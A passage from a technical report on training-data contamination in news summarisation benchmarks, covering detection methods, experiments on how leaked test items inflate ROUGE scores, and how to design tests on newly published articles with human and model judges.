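Across four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the average AUC was 0.70 for a 7B Qwen model and 0.64 for a 7B DeepSeek model, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing tests. These conditions were favourable because most of the problems were unlikely to have been in the pretraining data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems widely thought to have leaked, the AUC was only 0.59, but it rose to 0.88 on the tenth of the problems with the least sign of pretraining overlap. XSum is more like GSM8K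 in this respect, because many models' pretraining data probably included some of its stories.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of memorisation in a model's internal states. The researchers write similar versions of a question, blank out key information and measure how the internal states change at each layer. They expect a memorised question to produce larger changes than the similar versions when information is removed, and smaller changes when it is reworded. They tested LaRA and Self-Critique on three open models trained with reinforcement learning.

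| Model | Self-Critique, AUC | LaRA, AUC | Training problems LaRA found at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.70 | 0.63 | 19% |
| LIMR | 0.44 | 0.80 | 46% |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4% |

Self-Critique scored below chance on two of the three models, and LaRA was close to chance on Olmo. The last column is particularly uncertain because only 30 problems came from outside the training data, and 5% of 30 is one or two problems. All 30 came from a 2026 mathematics competition, while the training problems came from other sources, so LaRA may have partly detected differences in date or topic, as the earlier membership tests did. Tao and colleagues mostly avoided this by training on half of a problem set and comparing that half with the other.

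Both teams built their tests for reasoning tasks, and neither tested a summariser. The closest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who applied Self-Critique to Llama-3-8B models trained on preferences between answers to general requests. The AUC was 0.62 for both PPO and DPO, and 0.64 and 0.70 for two newer methods.

Tests that look for a lack of variety in a model's answers may be harder to apply to summaries. A mathematics problem often has several solutions, but two faithful summaries of a short article have to cover much the same facts. Preference training also makes a model's summaries more alike, even for articles it hasn't trained on, so those articles could easily look memorised. In their quiz paper, Golchin and Surdeanu report a similar failure in another test of this kind, which flags nearly every item on tasks where answers vary little to begin with, including summarisation.

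Researchers could test Self-Critique and LaRA by preference-training a summariser on a random half of a set of new articles, then checking whether either method can tell the two halves apart. Until someone does, a result from either method is weak evidence about a preference-trained summariser.

### What low overlap with the references means

Some evaluators skip these tests and compare the model's ordinary outputs with the references. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) presents a system that uses several language-model agents to summarise novels, films and television programmes. To check the underlying model, Mistral Large, Kim and Kim had it summarise items from four benchmarks zero-shot and counted the four-word sequences its summaries shared with the references. The overlap was between 0.66% and 2.00%. They concluded that contamination was "negligible" and that the model had not memorised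 the references.

The figures show that the model wasn't reciting the references when asked for a summary. Kim and Kim also found an overlap of at most 0.15% for eight-word sequences, so the low average is unlikely to include many references recited in full. Direct copying therefore can't explain much of the model's score.

The figures don't show that the references were absent from the training data, or even that the model couldn't recognise them. In Golchin and Surdeanu's experiment, models that had trained on every test item could complete at most 1% of them, even with the dataset's name and the first part of the text in the prompt. Kim and Kim gave no such cues, so a contaminated model could easily have produced the same low overlap. The model might also have learned the plots from other summaries and described them in its own words.

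High overlap can also mislead. CNN/DailyMail references reuse many phrases from the article, so a model that never saw the references in training will still reproduce some of those phrases if it copies from the article. Before treating any figure as high or low, an evaluator should measure the overlap on similar articles published after the training cutoff.

### From a test result to a probability

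The meaning of a positive or negative result depends on the test's error rates and on how likely contamination was beforehand. Suppose a test catches 60% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Out of 200 models, half of them contaminated, it would give these results:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 contaminated models | 60 | 40 |
| 100 clean models | 20 | 80 |

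Of the 80 models that test positive, 60 are contaminated, so a positive result raises the probability of contamination from 50% to 75%. Of the 120 that test negative, 40 are contaminated, so a negative result lowers it only from 50% to 33%.

A 50% starting probability that a model has not seen an old public benchmark may be too high. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that most, if not all, public test sets with answers end up in widely used pretraining data. Changing the starting probability leads to very different conclusions from the same test.

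| Probability before the test | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |

If an evaluator starts out 90% sure that a model has seen XSum's references, a negative result should only lower that to 82%, so it would be wrong to call the model uncontaminated.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, a positive result triples the odds of contamination, because the true positive rate of 60% is three times the false positive rate of 20%. Two independent positives would multiply the odds by nine, raising a 50% probability of contamination to 90%. But Min-K% Prob and a comparison of old and new articles can both wrongly flag an old story as memorised, so positives from both may be little stronger evidence than a positive from one.

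The 60% and 20% rates are invented, and nobody has established the real ones for current models on news summaries. An evaluator can estimate them by running the test on several open models with searchable training data, such as Olmo 3, and checking the results against a search of that data. The rates may still differ for a closed model that is larger or had different training. A report should therefore give the test, the number of items, the threshold and the result on fresh articles, and describe a negative result as "no overlap detected".

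## Estimating how much overlap changes a score

An evaluator who suspects overlap also needs to know how many points it could add to a score. The most direct way to find out is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the benchmark. Two teams did this for news summarisation in 2024, both using GPT-2 models from 2019 with at most 774 million parameters. Researchers have since run larger experiments on translation, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which give some idea of how far to trust the GPT-2 figures.

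### Adding the test set to a small model's training data

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of general text. For a second version, they added all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles to the training data once. For a third, they included the test prompt ("TL;DR:") and the reference summary with each article. They trained each version three times and scored the summaries with ROUGE and UniEval, a model that rates summaries from 0 to 1.

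| Added to the training data | ROUGE-1 (± standard deviation) | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | UniEval, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.8 ± 1.3 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 0.60 |
| Articles | 26.8 ± 0.5 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 0.62 |
| Articles, prompt and references | 28.8 ± 0.1 | 10.7 | 19.5 | 0.70 |

Adding the references along with the articles raised ROUGE-1 by 4.0 points, well beyond the variation between runs. The 2.1-point gain from the articles alone is less certain because the uncontaminated model's scores varied so much. All three versions summarised poorly. Even the contaminated model scored far below the 40.3 that See and colleagues got by copying an article's first three sentences.

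The researchers also added up to 20 copies of the test set. ROUGE kept rising with the number of copies, but the UniEval scores rose and then fell. Extra copies taught the model more of the references' wording without making its summaries better.

A 774-million-parameter model gained less, with ROUGE-1 rising from 27.5 to 28.4. Jiang and colleagues included 60 copies of the test set with references in its 19.8 billion training tokens, the same share as 10 copies for the small model. They trained only one model of each kind, so a difference of about one point could be chance.

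A copy of the test set also makes up a much smaller share of the training data for current models. One copy of the CNN/DailyMail test split with its references is about 9.6 million tokens, or 0.3% of the small model's training text. The share would be about 4,500 times smaller in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the reported size of Llama 3 70B's training data.

### Test items compared with similar articles

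Training on test items also gives a model practice at the task, and practice on other articles might help just as much. Palavalli and colleagues separated the effect of seeing the test items from the effect of practice, using GPT-2 Large. They continued its pretraining on the test items in one of five forms, then fine-tuned it on separate article-summary pairs. For each contaminated model, they trained a control on different articles from the same benchmark, presented in the same form. The table gives ROUGE-1, averaged over three runs.

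| Extra pretraining data | CNN/DailyMail: test items | CNN/DailyMail: other articles | XSum: test items | XSum: other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and reference, unchanged | 29.8 | 29.8 | 26.5 | 26.4 |
| The same, scattered among other text | 29.7 | 28.9 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| Reference only | 28.3 | 28.9 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Article with a GPT-3.5 summary | 31.3 | 31.2 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| Reference first, then article | 29.2 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 25.3 |

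With no extra pretraining, the fine-tuned model scored 27.2 on CNN/DailyMail and 26.3 on XSum. Most forms of extra data raised the CNN/DailyMail score, but including the test items made little difference. On average, scores were 0.2 points higher with the test items than with other articles on CNN/DailyMail, and 0.3 points higher on XSum.

The largest difference, 1.0 point, was for XSum with the reference before the article, as on a BBC page. In that order, extra pretraining on other articles lowered the model's score by a point, while extra pretraining on the test items left it unchanged. Pretraining on a crawled page may therefore help somewhat with that page's own test item, even though it is poor practice for the task.

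Fine-tuning directly on the test split had a much larger effect, with scores of 33.6 on CNN/DailyMail and 29.9 on XSum. So the model could learn the answers, but it learned little about them from the pretraining text. Palavalli and colleagues don't know what GPT-2's original training data contained. If it already included some test items, the true effect would be larger than they measured.

### Why filtering gives only a rough answer

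Most developers can't afford to train a second model without the benchmark, but they can remove the overlapping items from the test and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this for PEGASUS on XSum, where 15% to 20% of the references overlapped with C4. The model's ROUGE scores fell by less than one point.

Overlap can have a large effect on individual items but change the average only slightly. If a fraction p of the items overlap and score g points higher than the rest, removing them lowers the average by p × g. A fall of just under one point is compatible with overlapping items scoring almost 5 points higher if they make up 20% of the test, or almost 7 points higher if they make up 15%. Some of that difference could arise because the overlapping stories are easier to summarise.

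The check depends on finding the overlap. Developers often divide test items into "clean" and "dirty" according to how much of their wording occurs in the training data, then report that the model does about equally well on both. Jiang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2's definition. They used the same labels for an uncontaminated model and for one that had trained on every item with its reference, so the "clean" items were not clean for the second model. The contaminated model's UniEval score was 0.65 on clean items and 0.70 on dirty ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.60 for the uncontaminated model. Contamination had raised the scores on both groups, so comparing the groups would have revealed little of its effect.

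Jiang and colleagues flagged training documents that shared wording with the test data, removed different amounts of them, and retrained the model each time. Its scores didn't change in any consistent direction. In some cases they removed over 30% of the tokens and the model did about as well as before. Many of the flagged documents evidently had nothing to do with the test answers.

### Repeated wording in XSum's training references

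A model trained on XSum's training split but not its test split can still benefit from wording that the two splits share. In *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) sorted test items by the percentage of four-word sequences in the reference summary that also occurred in training references. This overlap was at most 5% for 690 of XSum's test items and over 70% for 819.

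Fine-tuned systems, including PEGASUS, had ROUGE-2 scores up to five times higher on the most similar group than on the least similar. On CNN/DailyMail the ratio was about 1.5. Part of the gap may arise because stories with stock phrases are more predictable, so a summariser with no memory of the training references might also do better on them.

But the systems had clearly memorised some content. Choubey and colleagues gave three XSum-trained systems a later CNN story about a witness in the congressional investigation of the January 2021 Capitol riot. All three summaries described the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election instead, which XSum's training references mention repeatedly. On a test article from the benchmark's own period, the same memorised content could match the reference.

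To reduce rote learning, the researchers limited how often any four-word sequence could recur in the training references. They applied the limit to the last training stage of BRIO, a system that learns to favour summaries with high ROUGE scores. The version without the limit scored 0.3 points higher on ROUGE-2 on XSum's test split. But on 100 newer CNN articles, annotators found more of the important content in the limited version's summary 36% of the time, and less 13% of the time. The annotators were three of the paper's authors, so the comparison would be worth repeating with independent raters. As it stands, it is an example of a summariser scoring higher on a benchmark but doing worse on new articles.

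### Larger models

Translation is a useful substitute for summarisation because in both tasks the model writes a whole text and the metric compares its wording with a reference. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They removed test items that already overlapped with the training data, then added the rest to that data in controlled amounts, about nine-tenths of the way through training. The table gives the average change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared word sequences, over 13 language pairs.

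| Copies of each item | 1B: source and translation | 8B: source and translation | 8B: source only | 8B: translation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10 | +3.4 | +8.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 100 | +5.2 | +14.6 | −0.3 | +1.1 |

The larger model gained more, unlike in Jiang's experiment. Very little of the gain came from better translation. With 100 copies, the 8B model's English-to-German score rose by 16.6 points on the contaminated 2023 test but by only 2.1 on a 2024 test that it hadn't seen.

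If news summarisation works the same way, training on articles without their reference summaries would raise scores only slightly, while training on a story that many websites had copied with its opening sentence could raise them a lot. However, the added translations were in the same format as the test. The gain was smaller when the source and translation appeared as separate texts, so an ordinary web page might also have less effect.

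### Forgetting, and what later training brings back

Models forget much of what they saw early in training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added four copies of several multiple-choice benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, partway through its pretraining. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

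They also trained a model with 124 million parameters on about seven times as much text as is usually considered efficient for its size. By the end, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times early in training than on questions it had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with the newer OLMo 2 design. It also finds substantial forgetting, but the effect of seeing a question 144 times was still statistically significant.

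Bordt's and Kocyigit's teams both found that copies spread throughout training had a more lasting effect than copies concentrated in one period. A news story that stays online for years can appear in many editions of Common Crawl, so its copies may well be spread throughout training.

The effect can also fade during pretraining and return afterwards. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test near the start of 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining. They used Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test items, and the contaminated models then scored 2 to 4 points higher in most cases.

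The type of later training mattered too. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the contaminated tests, but after GRPO they were also slightly better on similar tests they hadn't been trained on. The GRPO rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether the answer was correct, so it is unknown whether training on human preferences between summaries would bring back the effect of leaked references in the same way.

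Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a more mixed effect. They trained models with up to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Fine-tuning on the training split improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies. It worsened predictions in models that had seen more, apparently because they forgot some of the solutions they had memorised.

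They also found that rewording the problems removed the whole benefit of contamination, which shows that the models had memorised text rather than learned mathematics. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones, particularly when the model chose its tokens more randomly. If the same holds for summaries, a model should recite XSum's 23-word references more easily than CNN/DailyMail's longer ones.

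Contamination has a larger effect during fine-tuning than during pretraining, since there is less other text to dilute it and less time for the model to forget it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7B Qwen2.5 model scored 53.3% on average after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. News reference summaries in an instruction-tuning set could therefore affect scores more than the same summaries in a web crawl, although nobody seems to have measured this for summarisation with a current model.

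### A worked estimate

If a fraction p of the test items overlap and each gains g points on average, the benchmark average rises by

p × g.

With 20% overlap and a gain of 4 points per item, as in Jiang's experiment with references, the score rises by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. The table shows how the rise varies with the overlap and the gain per item. The 15-point column is a stress test because it is based on the BLEU gain of the 8B translation model with 100 copies, and BLEU points don't convert into ROUGE points.

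| Share of items that overlap | 2 points per item | 4 points per item | 15 points per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% (XSum references found in C4) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

Reciting references would have a much larger effect per item. In Golchin and Surdeanu's test, GPT-4 could complete 7% of XSum's references exactly or nearly exactly when given the start of each one. If a model recited 7% of the references perfectly when asked for summaries, and scored 30 on ROUGE-1 for the rest, each recited item would gain 70 points and the average would rise by 0.07 × 70 = 4.9 points. This is close to a worst case for that level of memorisation, because a normal request for a summary doesn't include the start of the reference.

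Task exposure has to be added separately, because it can affect every item. If it is worth t points, the total rise is

t + p × g.

In Palavalli's experiment, fine-tuning on other articles from the benchmark raised ROUGE-1 by 5.2 points on CNN/DailyMail (from 22.0 to 27.2) and by 13.8 points on XSum (from 12.5 to 26.3). These gains are far larger than any from including the test items in pretraining. A modern instruction-tuned model would probably gain less from such fine-tuning, because it can already respond to requests for summaries. Still, an evaluator who counts only leaked test items may miss most of the effect of overlap on the score.

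### Higher ROUGE, worse summaries

These estimates apply to scores that reward similarity to the reference summary. Human ratings can change in the opposite direction, because many of the references are poor. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, raters judged XSum's references faithful 37% of the time, compared with 84% for CNN/DailyMail's.

Suppose a model's own XSum summaries score 30 on ROUGE-1 and are faithful 97% of the time, but it recites the reference summary for 20% of the articles. The recited summaries score 100 and are faithful 37% of the time. The model's average ROUGE-1 rises to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44, while its faithfulness falls to 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 37% = 85%. Recitation would therefore make the model look much better on ROUGE-1 but noticeably worse on faithfulness.

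A model can pick up the faults of reference summaries by imitating them, without memorising them. Five XSum examples lowered the largest tuned GPT-3 model's faithfulness to the article from 0.97 to 0.77, but raised its coherence from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. Fine-tuned PEGASUS, which had trained on XSum's whole training split, scored 0.57 for faithfulness.

Better reference summaries change which outputs score well on ROUGE. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise some of the same articles, and raters judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful. With the new summaries as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. A model that had memorised the BBC's sentences would also lose most of its advantage with these references.

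Poor reference summaries help explain a result that might otherwise look like contamination. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points below fine-tuned systems on the standard benchmarks, yet people preferred its summaries of new articles. Copying references should have given GPT-3 high ROUGE scores, so it is unlikely to explain the preference. Overlap with preference data remains a possible cause, since it can raise human ratings without raising ROUGE.

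### Does unknown overlap make a score invalid?

Critics of benchmark results often move directly from "we don't know what the model was trained on" to "the score is meaningless". Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The test articles and references were public before the model's training cutoff.
2. The evaluator doesn't know whether the training data included them.
3. Training on them can raise the score.
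4. The rise could be large enough to make the claim based on the score false.
5. A score supports a claim only if the evaluator can rule out a rise of that size.

It follows that the score doesn't support the claim. For most closed models, there is little dispute about when CNN/DailyMail and XSum were published, or that the evaluator doesn't know what was in the training data. The experiments show that references in the training data can raise ROUGE, though they may lower human ratings of faithfulness. The last premise is reasonable if "rule out" means having good evidence that the rise is too small to undermine the claim, rather than being certain about the training data. The remaining question is the size of the rise, and how large a rise would matter depends on what the evaluator is claiming.

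The argument holds against a claim about the absolute level, such as "this model scores 32 on news it hasn't seen". If overlap raises the score by even one point, the figure is wrong, and the evaluator can't correct it without knowing the overlap. The evaluator can at most report a range under stated assumptions. If task exposure adds 0 to 5 points and leaked items add 0 to 1, a measured 32 corresponds to a score between 26 and 32 on unseen articles.

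Overlap distorts a ranking only when it inflates some models' scores more than others. If it adds 2.0 points to one score and 1.5 to another, the comparison is off by half a point, which could explain a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 6. Zhang and colleagues found that among large language models, a lead of more than 5 ROUGE-L points usually went with better human ratings. But the comparison fails if only one of the models has trained on the benchmark's training split, because that alone can add more than 5 points.

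Comparing two versions of one base model removes some, but perhaps not all, of the distortion. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, supervised fine-tuning usually brought out more of the leaked information than GRPO did, even when both started from the same contaminated model. One training method could therefore score higher on a benchmark because it is better at recovering leaked answers.

Not knowing the training data weakens the claim of zero-shot generalisation most. That claim concerns how the model was trained, so even an accurate ROUGE score cannot establish it. If the model had been trained on summarisation examples, the claim would be false even if no test item had leaked.

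The argument is weakest against the claim that readers would find the summaries useful. Readers don't care whether the skill came from pretraining, human feedback or training on BBC stories, as long as it works on today's news. ROUGE on XSum is poor evidence of usefulness even without overlap. Human ratings are better evidence, because a model that recited the reference summaries would usually be rated lower. But ratings can still overstate usefulness when the articles are old. A model may know from its training how a 2015 story turned out and who was involved, and can use that knowledge to avoid mistakes it would make with a story published today.

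## Designing a news summarisation test that does not depend on the training data

The simplest protection against unknown training data is to test the model on articles written after it was trained, since it may have trained on any older story. The evaluator still has to choose the articles, decide whether to commission reference summaries, control how the model writes its summaries, and find suitable judges.

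### The 2022 test on new CNN and BBC articles

Goyal and colleagues used this approach to test instruction-tuned GPT-3. They collected 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC between March and June 2022. They left out the Daily Mail because many people consider it unreliable.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with T0 and BRIO, which had both been trained on the standard benchmarks. They used two versions of BRIO, one fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and the other on XSum. They asked GPT-3 for three sentences for a CNN article and one for a BBC article, to match the benchmarks' styles. When BRIO's summary of a BBC article was obviously broken, they replaced it with one of its lower-ranked candidates. If none was better, they removed the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again.

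For each outlet, 60 paid participants each judged summaries of five articles, so every article had three judges. US residents judged the CNN summaries and UK residents the BBC ones, because they were more likely to know the background. For each article, participants saw all three summaries, chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed, and explained their choices in writing. The researchers told them to check the facts carefully and choose what they would like to see when browsing the web, but did not define a good summary. The table gives the percentage of articles on which most judges made each choice.

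| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3 led the next-best system by 22 points on CNN and 27 on the BBC, and both leads were statistically significant. Memorised benchmark summaries can't explain these leads, since the articles were new.

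The judges preferred GPT-3's summaries overall, but they often disagreed on individual articles. The three judges unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best on fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one judge chose BRIO's on more than 60% of the CNN articles. Length may also have helped GPT-3. Its CNN summaries averaged about 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, and judges often complained that T0's were too short. Limiting the number of sentences doesn't make summaries equally long, so a new test should limit the number of words.

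### Choosing the articles

| Test material | What the model may have seen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark articles with new references | the articles, their old references and ratings of their summaries | the model may know the story already |
| Articles published after the model's release | earlier stories about the same events | each new model needs new articles |
| Unpublished articles | nothing, if the texts stay private | they are hard to get, and outsiders can't check the result |
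| A public test with regular new questions | the older questions | only the newest questions are safe |

Newly published articles suit most evaluations because they are easy to collect and resemble what users will give the model. The evaluator should fix the selection rule in advance, for example every tenth story from six outlets over four weeks, to avoid picking stories that favour one model. The model should receive the complete article, including the opening sentence that XSum removes, but not any highlight bullets, because they are already a summary.

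Unpublished texts give stronger protection against overlap with the training data. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used short stories that had never been online and asked their writers to judge the summaries. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each made faithfulness errors in over half of their summaries. Those models are now old, and fiction with hidden meanings and scrambled timelines is harder to summarise than most news, so the error rate is weak evidence about current news summaries. The method could still work for news if a newsroom supplied articles awaiting publication and the reporters judged the summaries. A reporter would notice a misreading that a crowd worker might miss, but would need to check each claim against the article rather than private knowledge of the story.

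Private texts can eventually end up in training data. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which uses a set of questions about annual reports that its creator kept off the web until publication, warns that a benchmark can become partly contaminated within months of its creation. Running the test can also leak it, because some developers train on users' conversations. An evaluator should use a service whose terms rule out such training, and collect new texts for the next round.

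A regularly updated test saves the evaluator from having to collect articles. *LiveBench* (2024) includes four tasks in which the model must paraphrase, simplify, summarise or write a story about a recent Guardian article. The instructions add requirements such as a word limit, and a program scores the answers without a model judge. A program can easily check a word limit, but not whether a summary includes the right points, so a high score is better evidence of following instructions than of summarising well.

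*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. That may be too slow for current models. OpenAI collected data for GPT-6 Astra until four weeks before its release. If each monthly batch used that month's news and replaced the oldest questions, then on release day only about a sixth of the test would have been newer than the model's training data. An evaluator should therefore look for a separate score on the newest questions.

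### Commissioning new references

Human judges can rate a summary against the article alone, so a test doesn't always need reference summaries. References are necessary for ROUGE and for comparing a model with human writers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of hotel descriptions and reviews, points out that written references are expensive and can leak into training data.

Zhang and colleagues commissioned new reference summaries for 50 articles from each of the two standard benchmarks, restoring the opening sentences to the XSum articles. They chose six freelance writers, who had experience writing things such as blog posts and product descriptions, by having candidates summarise five articles. Three writers summarised each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes and earned the writer $4, so 300 summaries would cost $1,200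 in fees.

The researchers set the limit in words because a limit in sentences had produced summaries of very different lengths in a pilot. The best instruction-tuned GPT-3 model consistently exceeded its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. An evaluator should run a similar pilot for each model and adjust the requested length until the average lengths match.

Crowd workers rated the new references 4.39 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.59 for the originals. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, six judges preferred the freelancers' summaries and GPT-3's equally often overall. But individual judges consistently preferred one or the other, and agreement between judges was close to chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect). One judge had paraphrased when writing summaries for the study, yet preferred GPT-3's summaries, which copied more from the articles, 57%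 of the time. An average near 50% can hide strong disagreement, so evaluators should report each judge's preferences as well as the total.

Writing new reference summaries for an existing benchmark removes the benefit of memorising the original ones. The articles are still old, though, so the model's training data may include the same stories or ratings of summaries of them.

Liu and colleagues also commissioned new summaries for their 2026 comparison of five models with human writers. They recruited 81 people, banned AI tools and allowed up to two hours per summary. One of the five datasets consists of groups of English news articles. When the new summaries replaced the original references for 24 items from this dataset, people's lead over the models' average rose from 0.38 to 0.44 points for informativeness and from 0.32 to 0.38 for faithfulness.

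Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination had hidden part of the human advantage. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models were still summarising the same old articles. The new writers also had the same detailed instructions as the models, and these better instructions could have widened the gap even if no model had seen the original references.

### What can spoil a test on new articles

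A stated training cutoff may apply only to pretraining, while later training uses newer text. Anthropic's data collection for Claude Opus 5, for example, continued into the month of its release. It is therefore safest to use articles published after the release of the exact version under test. With an open model, the evaluator can download the weights and test them on articles published later. With a closed model, the evaluator should choose a dated version if the developer offers one, and record its name and the date of every run.

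A developer can also update a closed model during the test. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In a handful of cases, their answers were clearly inconsistent. Either an update or chance variation can cause this, so an evaluator should have the model summarise the same few articles several times at the start of the test and again at the end. If the summaries differ more between the two periods than within each, this suggests that the model has changed.

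Web search must be off. A consumer app may search without being told to, so the evaluator should use the developer interface with no tools enabled.

New articles may also repeat old reporting. If the BBC reported this year on an inquest into the plane crash on the Portuguese beach, its background paragraphs might repeat much of the original report. The evaluator can search news archives for long word sequences that the new articles share with earlier ones, and favour events that began after the model's release. Follow-up stories are a normal part of the news, so it is better to score them separately than to leave them out.

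### Finding suitable judges

A model judge is fast and cheap, but it may favour its own writing. Liu and colleagues had the five models judge all the summaries, and normally excluded each model's ratings of its own work. When they included those ratings, the human summaries' lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points. On coherence, the human summaries went from 0.02 points ahead of GPT-5.4 to 0.13 points behind.

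Excluding a model's own ratings may not be enough, since models from one family can share preferences. A judge may also have helped produce the training data for another developer's model. Ai2 used GPT-4.1 to write example answers for Olmo 3 Instruct and to judge some of its preference pairs, so GPT-4.1 would be a poor judge of that model.

*Real-World Summarization* reports that model judges systematically marked too many errors or too few, depending on the model. The evaluator should therefore have people rate a sample and check that the model judge ranks the systems in the same order. In Liu and colleagues' test, model judges agreed with the human majority on between 71.5% and 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the criterion. That level of agreement may be enough to detect a large difference between two summarisers but not a small one.

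Human judges need checking too. Liu and colleagues tested 787 candidates on 20 items that experts had already rated, and kept the 167 whose ratings were close enough to the experts'. They then repeated 5% of the items to see whether the judges were consistent. All judges should see the summaries in random order, without the systems' names, and score faithfulness and content separately from style. Adding the article's first three sentences as an unlabelled summary shows whether the models improve on simple copying.

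### Practice at the task and training towards raters' taste

Testing a model on new articles can't remove the effect of earlier training on the same task. BRIO and T0 hadn't been trained on the articles Goyal and colleagues used, but they had been trained on thousands of stories from the same outlets, and the patterns they had learned carried over. A developer could likewise have trained a current model to summarise 200,000 older BBC stories, and its score on new BBC stories would partly reflect that training.

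Whether a model has been trained on news summarisation matters only for some claims. A newsroom that wants summaries of its own stories can count the effect of that training as part of the model's ability. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model handles unfamiliar work should add outlets and formats unlike those in the benchmarks, such as local newspapers or long investigations.

A test can also include unusual requests. Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-3 to summarise articles with a focus on one named person or organisation. Crowd workers preferred GPT-3's summaries 70% of the time to those of CTRLSum, a fine-tuned system built for such requests. A model that had only learned to imitate the BBC's opening sentences would be unlikely to do well on this task, though the developer may also have trained it on similar requests.

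Training towards raters' taste, such as a preference for longer summaries, is harder to separate from skill because it raises a model's ratings on every article, old or new. If the evaluator recruits similar raters, they will reward the same qualities. Comparing summaries of equal length removes part of this advantage. For a stricter test, someone who hasn't seen the summaries can list the five most important facts in each article, and the judges then count how many each summary includes and how many unsupported claims it adds. The evaluator should also recruit some judges from the intended readership, whose taste may differ from that of crowd workers.

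### Comparing scores on old and new articles

An evaluator who only has to choose between models can compare them on new articles and ignore the old benchmark. An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a published benchmark score needs results on both the new articles and the old benchmark. Goyal and colleagues informally compared GPT-3's summaries of older and newer articles and noticed no difference in quality, but they didn't measure it.

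A fall in ratings from old articles to new ones doesn't by itself indicate overlap with the training data, because the new articles may be harder to summarise. The evaluator therefore needs a second model that is known not to have trained on the old articles. This could be an open model, if the evaluator searches its training data and doesn't find them. Suppose the average ratings, out of 5, are as follows.

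| Model | Old articles | New articles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Model with known clean data | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The clean model's fall estimates how much harder the new articles are. Subtracting it from the suspect model's fall gives

excess fall = (4.5 − 4.3) − (4.2 − 4.1) = 0.1.

Whether 0.1 means anything depends on how much the ratings vary. If their standard deviation is 0.8 and each of the four averages comes from 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the excess fall is

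√(4 × 0.8² / 100) = 0.16.

The 95% interval is roughly 0.1 ± 0.31, or −0.2 to 0.4, so the data would be compatible with no overlap effect or with a substantial one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess fall of 0.1, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need

n = 4 × 0.8² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 2,000

ratings in each of the four groups, or 8,000 in total.

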